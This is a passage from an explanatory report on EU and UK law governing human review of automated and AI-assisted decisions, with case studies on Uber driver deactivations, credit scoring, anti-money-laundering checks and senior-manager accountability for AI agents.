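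The disadvantages are less visible. A company may never learn that Proxy IQ has misread its pay plan, whereas if it finds an error in an adviser's report, it can dispute the error publicly, and other investors who received the report will hear of it. Companies could also start to write their documents to suit the software, much as web publishers write for search engines.

Conflicts of interest may also be harder to handle. JPMorgan's bank lends to and advises many of the companies in which its funds hold shares. American securities regulators have long accepted that an investment firm can handle such a conflict by following an independent adviser's recommendation under a policy the firm has set in advance. A platform owned by the bank's own group is not independent in this way. JPMorgan could still protect its clients by fixing its voting rules in advance and keeping the bank's staff away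 from the platform.

There is little public evidence of how companies and other investors responded to JPMorgan's move during the 2026 voting season. Lawyers noticed it at once, and the law firm Winston & Strawn called it a turning point in *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026). Glass Lewis had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations from 2027 and tailor its advice to each client. Other investors may therefore stop using standard recommendations for reasons unrelated to JPMorgan.

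American funds must publish their votes every year, and their votes for the year to June 2026 were due by the end of August. Researchers can use them to measure how often JPMorgan's funds voted against the advisers' recommendations, and whether its funds disagreed with one another more or less than before. If hundreds of funds with different managers voted identically on nearly every contested question, that would cast doubt on whether the managers were really deciding how to vote.

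## Uber's fraud deactivations: when a court discounts human review

In the European Union, people have extra rights when a company makes an important decision about them by software alone. Four drivers and the ride-hailing company Uber disputed whether this had happened when Uber closed their accounts for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed every case. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 an appeal court found that Uber had not proved it for three of the four drivers.

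### From flag to closed account

Uber's software looks for signs that drivers are cheating. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the examples of taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The software that flagged the four drivers, ERAF, applied dozens of rules, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Uber could block a flagged driver's account temporarily while its risk team in Kraków investigated.

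Uber told the court that its internal protocols required the team to look at facts beyond the software's output. Two employees had to agree before Uber permanently closed an account.

The drivers saw almost none of this. Uber sent each of them a message saying that it had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver was accused of doing. A driver who took a long route because the police had closed a bridge could easily explain it, but only if Uber told her which trip looked suspicious.

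### Articles 15 and 22 in plain words

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 in principle bars companies from making solely automated decisions about people if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. Ending a driver's contract and income is clearly a decision of this kind.

A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their view and contest the decision.

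Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them. When a company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, admit that they and many other scholars had expected these provisions to have no practical effect.

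A company therefore benefits from showing that a person took part. If human review is genuine, Article 22 does not apply, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the right to an explanation of the logic then does not apply either. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered an explanation in such a case in 2020.

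European regulators warn that a company cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", in guidelines quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### Two courts and one review procedure

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's statement that a specialised team had investigated thoroughly. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim. But the finding rested on Uber's account of the review, which Gellert and colleagues explain the drivers had not contested. Under Dutch civil procedure, courts treat uncontested statements as proven.

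The same court had reached the opposite conclusion about six other drivers on 24 February 2021. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that the court ruled by default that their dismissals were solely automated, because Uber did not appear. Uber said it had not known about the case. In both cases, the side that left a claim unanswered lost on that point, so we can learn little from either ruling about what the reviewers did.

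On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the four drivers' case along with two related ones, one of them against the ride-hailing company Ola (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793, 796 and 804). This time Uber had to substantiate its account. For three of the drivers, the court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation used by WageIndicator's *April 2023*. These were the facts that mattered:

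| Question | Three drivers | Fourth driver |
|---|---|---|
| What did Uber's message say about the fraud? | Nothing specific | It described the behaviour |
| Did Uber speak to the driver before closing the account? | No sign of it | Yes, in a personal interview |
| What did reviewers know besides the flag? | Protocols required more facts, but Uber did not explain how staff had used them | They had heard the driver's account |
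| Could reviewers stop the closure? | On paper, since two had to agree | On paper, since two had to agree |
| Was the decision solely automated? | Yes | No |

Uber also gave the court no examples or figures for drivers whose accounts had depended on a conversation with the risk team after a temporary block. It could easily have produced them if the team worked as Uber described. A statement that staff had cleared, for example, 250 of 1,000 flagged drivers would have been much stronger evidence than a description of the protocol.

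The court's finding was about proof, and it did not establish that the staff in Kraków approved every flag without reading it. The drivers' union ADCU goes further in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, describing the review as "nothing more than a symbolic act". Uber still maintained that people had made the decisions. It told the trade publication TaxiPoint that the rulings concerned only a few drivers whose accounts it had closed between 2018 and 2020.

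The rule that two employees must agree was Uber's best safeguard on paper, but its value depends on whether the second employee judges the case independently. If the software flags 100 innocent drivers and each reviewer recognises an innocent driver half the time, two reviewers working independently would wrongly close about 25 accounts, because both have to make the mistake. They would close about 50 if the second merely confirmed the first's conclusion. At bunq, a colleague's confirmation did not stop the flower trader's account from being cleared.

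Even independent reviewers cannot use a fact that is missing from the file. If only the driver knows about the closed bridge, a third or fourth reviewer of the same trip data will not discover it. The court was therefore right to give so much weight to contact with the driver.

But the court may have trusted the interview too readily. An employee can make up her mind before an interview, and Uber closed the fourth account anyway. Because the interview led the court to accept that a person had decided, it did not find that Uber had wrongly refused to explain the algorithm to this driver.

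### What Uber had to disclose

The court ordered Uber to give the other three drivers the personal data behind the closures, so they could check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. Uber also had to reveal the factors in the decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola judgment of the same day, the court added that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. A company therefore has to explain much more than that the reason was "fraud", but it does not have to disclose its software's code.

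Uber objected that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection and let competitors copy its methods. Both concerns are reasonable, but Dutch law allows a company to refuse disclosure only as far as necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court held that Uber could not withhold everything, because it could provide part of the information and still protect its secrets.

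In another case, the Amsterdam District Court ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that the court found Uber's explanation for a third driver sufficient. Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, the equivalent of 146 days at €4,000 a day, and the amount would keep rising without a cap until it complied.

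According to ADCU, Uber had sent the two drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already discounted, but nothing useful about the profiling that came before it. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business model. A daily penalty suits this kind of dispute because a single modest fine could cost a company less than the withheld information is worth to it.

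### The fine of August 2026

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a much larger case, which began in 2020 when CNIL, the French data protection authority, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them.

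The fine covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent closures for low customer ratings. The authority found no human involvement in these decisions, so unlike the appeal court, it did not have to judge the quality of a review. The decisions CNIL lists do not include permanent closures for fraud, which were the subject of the court case.

Uber disputes the findings. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed each case before Uber permanently closed an account for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent closures. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and all temporary fraud suspensions. A driver who normally earns €150 a day would lose €1,050 during a seven-day suspension, even if a reviewer then cleared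 her.

Uber has appealed and there is no final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land still described this as a proposal when the fine came out. The change would help Uber argue that it needed automatic blocks to run its service, but Uber would still have to justify them under one of the exceptions.

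### When a score is the decision

Uber ran both the software and the human review. Often, though, one company calculates a score and another acts on it, and each can then say the other is responsible for the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

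The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all loan applications from people with low scores. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender would not have the information to do so.

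A compliance AI supplier that sells banks a score for each customer may itself be making decisions under Article 22 if its clients nearly always follow the score. However, customer checks against money laundering also have their own rule in Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation.

It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers a flag that a company's own staff review. If it does, Article 22 might still apply when a reviewer has full authority but follows the flag in, say, 99 cases out of 100, though the judgment sets no percentage.

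### What a useful explanation contains

The Court of Justice returned to the subject in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested the customer might not pay.

The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

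From an explanation of this kind, an Uber driver might learn that 14 of her last 60 trips were at least three kilometres longer than the suggested route, and that the software would not have flagged her for fewer than eight such trips. She could then look up the 14 trips and point out that a bridge was closed when she made ten of them. However, a dishonest driver would learn to avoid being flagged by taking no more than seven such trips.

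If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This is better than letting the company judge its own claim. But the procedure takes time, and a driver without an income may not be able to wait.

The Dutch data protection authority is drafting more detailed guidelines on explaining automated decisions. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that the draft distinguishes general explanations of a process from explanations of an individual decision. It adds that the authority wants explanations to help people check their data and challenge the outcome. Uber's message did not help the three drivers do either.

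### The Platform Work Directive

The GDPR rules leave a gap for drivers like the fourth one, whose case a person really reviewed. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), adopted in October 2024, largely closes it. The directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, and its rules on automated management also protect the self-employed. This matters for Uber drivers because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined on 27 January 2026 to treat all of them as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

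The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. This duty also applies when software only supported the decision, so a platform can no longer avoid giving reasons by adding a human reviewer.

The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority for the role, and can ask the platform to review it. The platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The directive also protects the platform's reviewers from dismissal or other punishment for overriding the software. A reviewer who fears for her job may otherwise approve the software's decisions to protect herself.

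The directive also requires that workers be protected from dismissal for using their rights under it. A platform can still dismiss a driver who has committed fraud, but a person must make the decision and the platform must be able to explain it.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The Commission can take a country that missed the deadline to the Court of Justice, but a driver there generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company such as Uber. The directive does not cover drivers in Britain, where some of the original claimants worked, because Britain has left the EU. In 2023, while the directive was still a proposal, ADCU's general secretary predicted that it would be a "paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. Lack of awareness is also a problem. PPC Land cites research by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five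 residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### A test for review that counts

The appeal judgment and the directive suggest four questions about any review of an individual decision:

1. Did the reviewer examine relevant facts beyond the software's output?
2. Could the affected person respond to a specific accusation before the decision became final?
3. Did the reviewer have the authority, knowledge and time to reach a different result, and do reviewers sometimes do so?
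4. Can the company prove all this for the case in question?

Uber failed the second and fourth questions for the three drivers, and nobody could answer the first without records. Answering the third question requires figures from many cases, because a reviewer who agrees with the software in one case may have reviewed it carefully or carelessly.

The draft guide from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, illustrates the first question with a warehouse worker whom software marks as a poor performer because she clocked in late. A reviewer sees that she had a dental appointment that day. The authority also warns that reviewers can bring biases that the software lacks, and that asking people for more information can itself be a burden. A review can therefore pass the four-question test and still reach the wrong result, because the test establishes only whether a person really decided.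 Judging the quality of the decision requires checking the outcomes.

For rare and serious decisions, such reviews take little time in total. Half-hour calls with each of the 126 drivers Uber says it deactivated over low ratings in 2021 would have taken 63 hours.

Human review is impractical for decisions that a platform makes every few seconds. In 2026 a Dutch foundation sued Uber over the software that sets drivers' pay and offers them trips. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* alleges that setting pay and offering trips this way also counts as automated decision-making under Article 22. It cites a preliminary expert report in which 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these claims. If the foundation is right, Uber would need one of the exceptions in Article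 22 or a different system, because it could hardly have an employee consider every trip. The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of such systems at least every two years, which could reveal a general fall in pay that no single trip would show.

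## The EU rule: human intervention in decisions about customers

Uber's fourth driver had no right to an explanation of the algorithm, because the court accepted that a person had decided to close the account. Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a law against money laundering, requires human intervention in certain decisions about customers and still entitles the customer to an explanation. From 10 July 2027, it applies directly, without any national law, to banks and most other firms with anti-money-laundering duties.

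### What Article 76(5) allows

Article 76(5) allows a bank to make decisions through automated processes, or through "processes involving AI systems", if it meets three conditions on the data, human intervention, and the customer's right to get an explanation and challenge the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 76(5) still applies when a person genuinely makes the decision, because the process can still involve AI.

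The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, the checks on who a bank's customers are and what they do. These data include identity documents, details of the company's owners, the purpose of the account and the transactions the bank sees while monitoring it. The system may not use browsing data collected for advertising. Which data qualify will partly depend on AMLA's *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority's detailed draft rules on the information banks need for these checks.

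The regulation is less clear about whether a model may use warnings from other banks. It lets banks exchange information about risky customers, but in a different chapter, so a strict reading would keep these warnings out of the model. Either way, a bank must assess such a warning itself before it turns a customer away.

The regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to:

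- start, refuse, keep or end a customer relationship;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, such as a money transfer for someone who has no account;
- increase or reduce the checks on a customer.

This list includes favourable decisions, so a person must be involved whether software opens an account for a nurse with a regular salary or turns her away. Raising an alert is not on the list, so software can still do that alone, but a person must intervene if the alert would place the customer under stricter checks. Holding a single payment for an existing customer is not on the list either, although it can harm a shopkeeper as much as a refused transfer can. The shopkeeper would have to rely on Article 22 for human review of that decision.

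Article 76 does not define "meaningful" or specify when the person must intervene. But it requires the intervention to "ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision", which suggests that someone has to look at each case. Checking a sample afterwards would probably not be enough, at least for refusals.

The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. This right appears to cover companies, which the GDPR does not protect. A bank might object, however, that the article's title mentions only personal data. The article sets no deadline for an answer and does not require a different employee to handle the challenge.

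The right to an explanation and a challenge does not extend to reports of suspicious activity. The regulation's ban on warning customers covers more than these reports, since a bank also may not disclose that it is analysing, or might analyse, possible money laundering. If a bank refuses a customer partly out of suspicion, it may have to leave its main reason out of the explanation, and the customer can then challenge only the reasons it gives.

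Another provision lets a bank outsource much of the work to a supplier, but not the decision to accept a customer, the choice of the customer's risk profile or the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. The bank remains fully liable for the supplier's mistakes and must be able to show its supervisor that it understands the reasons for what the supplier does. That will be difficult for a bank that relies mainly on a supplier's assurances, as most British financial firms do for the AI they buy.

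### A model recommends refusing a tractor dealer

Suppose a company with two employees applies for a bank account. It buys used tractors in the Netherlands and sells them in Moldova. The bank's model gives it a risk score of 82 out of 100 and recommends refusing every applicant above 75. The score is high mainly because the company is four months old, expects some customers to pay in cash, and has the same address as a company that went bankrupt after a fraud.

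The reviewer needs to see these reasons and the documents behind them, because the score alone gives her nothing to check. She should also know how often the model is wrong about young export companies, and she must be able to contact the owner. She soon finds that the address belongs to a business centre with 140 tenants. The owner sends her two purchase contracts and proof that the starting capital of €60,000 came from the sale of a flat.

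This establishes whether the model's facts were right, but she still has to decide whether a refusal is appropriate. The regulation requires banks to analyse each customer's risk individually and apply stricter checks where the risk is higher. It requires a bank to refuse an applicant only if it cannot carry out the required checks. The reviewer could therefore accept the tractor dealer, limit its cash deposits and look at the account again after three months.

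The bank must record her decision, the supporting documents and the justification, and keep these records for five years. The regulation explicitly requires this for refusals too. A useful record would also include the model's version and score, the facts she checked, the owner's answers, the alternatives she considered and her name. If she refuses the company, "high risk score" is not an adequate reason, because it only repeats the recommendation she was supposed to examine.

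The table estimates the cost for a bank with 100,000 applications a year. All the figures are assumptions.

| Work in one year | Cases | Time per case | Hours | Cost at €50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 3,000 | 45 minutes | 2,250 | €112,500 |
| Challenges by refused applicants | 300 | 2 hours | 600 | €30,000 |
| Recommended acceptances | 97,000 | 5 minutes | about 8,080 | about €404,000 |
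| Changes to the level of checks | 20,000 | 10 minutes | about 3,330 | about €167,000 |
| Total | | | about 14,270 | about €713,000 |

The bank would need about nine full-time employees, at a cost of roughly €7 per application. That is affordable, but the employees would spend only a fifth of their time on refusals and challenges, and more than half on applicants whom the model would accept. A manager looking for savings could cut the reviews of those applicants from five minutes to one and save almost 6,500 hours. One minute is hardly enough to read a file, so the rule's breadth may encourage reviewers to click "approve" without checking the model's decision.

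It would be better to treat acceptances and refusals differently. If the bank wrongly accepts a customer, it can still notice the mistake while monitoring the account, but nobody at the bank follows what happens to a business it has turned away. For simple acceptances, a person could approve narrow rules in advance and then check a sample of the decisions. I expect banks to ask for this, but the words "any decision" give them little support.

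### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 76 does not specify what a reviewer must know or what the software must show her. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is more specific, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

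According to SAIG's online guide, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it, and expressly mentions automation bias. In the version that the European Union (2024) adopted, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

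In a credit model, this could mean showing the main reasons next to each score and warning the reviewer when an applicant differs from the people in the training data. Rejecting the recommendation should also take no more effort than accepting it, because busy reviewers will approve if an approval takes one click and an override requires a written justification.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

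For a loan officer, competence means understanding lending and what the score measures. Her training should include cases the model got wrong. She has authority if she can approve a loan against the model's recommendation without asking a manager whose bonus depends on speed. Support includes enough time, access to the applicant's documents and a colleague who can answer technical questions. Article 26 sets no minimum for any of these, so a bank that gives her four minutes per file can claim to comply until a regulator or court finds otherwise.

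The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on a high-risk AI system. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that the firm using the system must explain clearly what part the system played and what the decision was mainly based on.

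### Most compliance tools are not high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI, includes judging whether people are creditworthy, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) asks how far this exception goes for banks, which have long used machine learning for customer checks.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system is not high-risk if its main purpose is fraud detection, according to the law firm William Fry. Tools against money laundering normally fall outside Annex III as well, unless they are also meant to assess creditworthiness. A bank would have another reason not to combine these two uses, since Article 76 prohibits using data processed under the regulation for commercial purposes.

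| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores people's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III lists this use |
| Model that recommends refusing an account because of money-laundering risk | Normally no | Annex III does not list it |
| Software mainly for detecting financial fraud by customers | No | The fraud exception applies |
| Software that flags workers for fraud and can cost them their jobs | Probably yes | The separate entry on employment has no fraud exception |
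| Assistant that answers staff questions about gifts | Normally no | It does not evaluate people for a listed purpose |

Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines count bank accounts among the services "necessary for people to fully participate in society". Yet because of the fraud exception, a model that helps to deny someone an account over money-laundering risk is normally exempt from the duties that apply to a model that helps to deny her a loan. The exception keeps fraud controls cheap and quick to change, which is a reasonable aim, but an applicant whom a model wrongly flags as a money-laundering risk needs a competent reviewer as much as one whom it wrongly classifies as poor.

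The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk because it cannot change the system's purpose. Providers can claim an exemption for a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. They also cannot avoid the rules by splitting one system into several parts that look harmless. The guidelines exclude tools that assess only companies, so a credit model for firms like the tractor dealer would not be high-risk.

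Human involvement may matter more under a different part of the Act, which bans predicting solely from profiling whether a person will commit a crime. *Monitoring fraud under the Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, argues by analogy with Article 22 that an assessment rests solely on profiling when no person takes part. On that reading, adding a human reviewer could make an otherwise banned fraud system lawful. The ban has applied since February 2025.

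### The new timetable

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those in Articles 14 and 26, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and that the others are still in development.

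The amendment also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a bank puts a credit model into service in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the model's design changes significantly. This rewards banks for buying early and leaving the model unchanged, even if a redesign would make it easier to oversee. Article 76 has no such exemption, and it takes effect almost five months before the high-risk duties.

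The same amendment weakened the AI Act's general rule on staff knowledge. Firms previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The old rule was the Act's most relevant training duty for reviewers of money-laundering models, whom Article 26 normally does not cover. A bank can still use Articles 14 and 26 as a voluntary checklist, which would give it a good start in explaining to a supervisor why its human intervention was meaningful.

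### Can a reviewer do what the rule expects?

Article 76 is based on the assumption that human intervention makes decisions more accurate. This is true only if the reviewer can find errors, has enough time and is willing to reject the recommendation.

Whether she can find the error depends on its type. She can see from documents that 140 companies share an address, and she can learn about the sale of a flat by asking. But if the model overestimates the risk of all young export companies, each file may look reasonable on its own. Someone has to compare hundreds of decisions to notice the pattern.

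Reviewers learn little from experience, because they never find out whether a company they refused was honest. The bank could learn more by accepting some borderline applicants under strict checks and following what happens to them.

Giving reviewers enough time is mainly a question of money, but their willingness to overrule the model depends on who gets the blame. If the reviewer accepts the tractor dealer and it turns out to launder money, the file will show that she ignored a warning. If she refuses an honest company, it will probably go to another bank, and she will hear no more about it. The regulation adds to this imbalance by shielding employees from liability when they report a suspicion in good faith, even if there was no crime, while Article 76 does not similarly protect someone who accepts a customer against the model's recommendation. The Platform Work Directive does protect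 reviewers who override software, and banks could adopt the same rule.

These weaknesses multiply. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 recommended refusals are wrong. If each of the three requirements holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others, reviewers will correct about 307 of the errors, at a cost of about €370 each. If each holds in only 60% of cases, reviewers will correct about 130, at about €870 each. Reviewers will also wrongly accept some of the other 2,400 applicants, which could cancel out part of the gain. These percentages are invented. An experiment with 1,411 professionals, described later, gives a better idea of how reviewers behave.

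Even so, the rule is worth having. €870 is a modest price for correcting a wrongful refusal, since a company without a bank account can barely pay its suppliers. The reviewer can also use facts that the model may never be given, because the data limit applies only to the system. If the company challenges the refusal, the bank has an employee who can explain why she made it. A supervisor can question her, and her employer can discipline her if she never opened the file. The regulation makes the bank liable, so the bank must ensure that one of its employees answers for the decision.

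Reviewers also slow the harm when a model suddenly goes wrong. In the example, the bank's model recommends 3,000 refusals a year, or about 12 per working day. If a faulty update tripled that number, the reviewers would get 36 files a day and would probably ask why. A fully automated system would send out all 36 refusals without that check.

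## The British rule: a named manager answers for the system

Article 76 of the EU's money-laundering regulation requires a person to take part in each important decision about a customer. British financial regulators rely more on making a named senior manager responsible for each part of a bank's business, including any AI used there. That manager has to be able to defend how much human review she chose.

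### Statements, steps and sanctions

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish bank executives, who could usually say that the mistakes had happened several levels below them or that a committee had made the decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since the end of 2019. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

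A person needs a regulator's approval before taking a senior management post. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business she will answer for. A bank must also keep a map of how its managers' statements fit together. The certification half of the regime covers less senior staff who could do serious harm in their jobs, and the firm itself must confirm every year that they are fit for the work.

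A senior manager must take reasonable steps to keep her area under effective control and within the rules. If she delegates a task, she must give it to an appropriate person and oversee how that person does it. An AI agent is not a person, so giving it a task is arguably not delegation, and she answers for the agent as she would for any other system.

The named manager is guilty only if the regulator proves that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for that area at the time, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end the breach. Parliament first passed a law requiring managers to prove their innocence, but it replaced that rule in 2016.

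A regulator can fine the named manager any amount, criticise her publicly, suspend her or ban her from the industry. Her employer is not allowed to pay the fine. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years.

### Six months of wrongly closed alerts

At a hypothetical bank, the monitoring system raises 4,000 alerts a month. An AI agent closes about 3,000 of them as innocent and passes the rest to analysts. About 0.5% of the agent's closures have always been wrong. At the start of March, the team that runs the agent instructs it to treat a payment as explained if the customer has already explained a similar one. The agent applies "similar" too broadly and starts closing alerts about senders whom nobody at the bank has checked. At the end of August, the police ask about one of these customers. The bank then discovers that 360 of the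 agent's 18,000 closures since the new instruction, or 2%, were wrong.

The bank answers to the FCA for any breach of the money-laundering rules. Among individuals, the FCA would look first at the senior manager whose statement of responsibilities covers financial crime, who in many banks is the money laundering reporting officer. She may object that the technology department ran the agent, and the head of technology, also a senior manager, may reply that closing alerts is compliance work. The bank can settle this beforehand by writing good statements, for instance ones that name who approves changes to the agent's instructions. If the statements leave it open, the FCA can investigate both managers and treat the gap as evidence of poor control. British banks therefore can't decide who is responsible case by case, which many financial firms would prefer to do.

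The analysts and the engineer who changed the instructions have to follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with due skill and care. They answer for their own carelessness but not for the whole system. If the reporting officer left in June, her successor answers only for the time since then but would need to explain why she did not find the fault either.

The regime does not cover the company that supplied the AI model. In spring 2026 the Treasury was gathering evidence on whether to designate large AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Designation would give regulators powers over the provider's services, but the bank's manager would still answer for the system.

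### What would count as reasonable steps

*New winds blowing*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, hinted in October 2024 at guidance on what counts as reasonable steps for managers who use AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers. Until such guidance exists, managers have to work out for themselves what evidence would convince a regulator.

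Kroll's *Future State* (2026), a consultancy's advice to investment firms, recommends testing financial-crime models with invented fraud cases, tracking both false positives and missed cases, and keeping a simpler system or manual process ready in case the AI fails. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June mention adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system fail, and auditable records of decisions alongside human review. The consortium brings together experts from finance, technology companies and universities, so these practices are not official requirements.

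For the bank in the example, the difference between good and poor evidence might look like this:

| Step | Evidence that would help the manager | Evidence of little use |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff ran the changed agent on old alerts with known answers and on invented laundering cases | The supplier's accuracy figures |
| Limits | The agent could not close alerts on high-risk customers or large payments | An instruction telling the agent to be careful |
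| Sampling | Analysts re-examined 200 random closures a month, with a fixed number of errors that triggered an investigation | Analysts looked at some closures when they had time |
| Record of changes | A dated entry for the March change, with the reason, the test results and the approver's name | A copy of the current instructions |
| Power to stop | A named employee could switch the agent off, and the bank had practised working without it | A right to end the supplier's contract |

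Sampling matters most here because the usual management figures would barely show the fault, which adds about 45 closures a month to a total of some 3,000.

Re-examining a closure takes 20 minutes, so checking 200 a month takes about 67 hours, while checking all 3,000 would take 1,000 hours. The sample would contain an average of one wrong closure at the agent's normal error rate and four after the March change. If the manager ordered an investigation whenever she found four or more, she would raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal months. The real fault would have a 57% chance of triggering an investigation in any one month and a 92% chance within three months. She would probably have stopped the agent by the end of May, after about 180 wrong closures instead of 360.

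This assumes that the analysts can recognise a wrong closure, and bunq's handling of the flower trader shows that they may not. But a manager with these records could show what she did and why it was proportionate, even though the agent still made 180 mistakes. A manager who had approved the change without testing it would have a much weaker defence, however many analysts she employed.

### Why officials doubt review of every output

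*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), published on 21 May 2026, reported that officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought overall accountability more important than a human in the loop. A human in the loop is a person who checks or approves what an AI system does, and the FSB coordinates financial authorities in the major economies. Another version of the article names the second organisation as IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, rather than the FSB. In that version, the regulators argue that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and that firms should make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used the technology.

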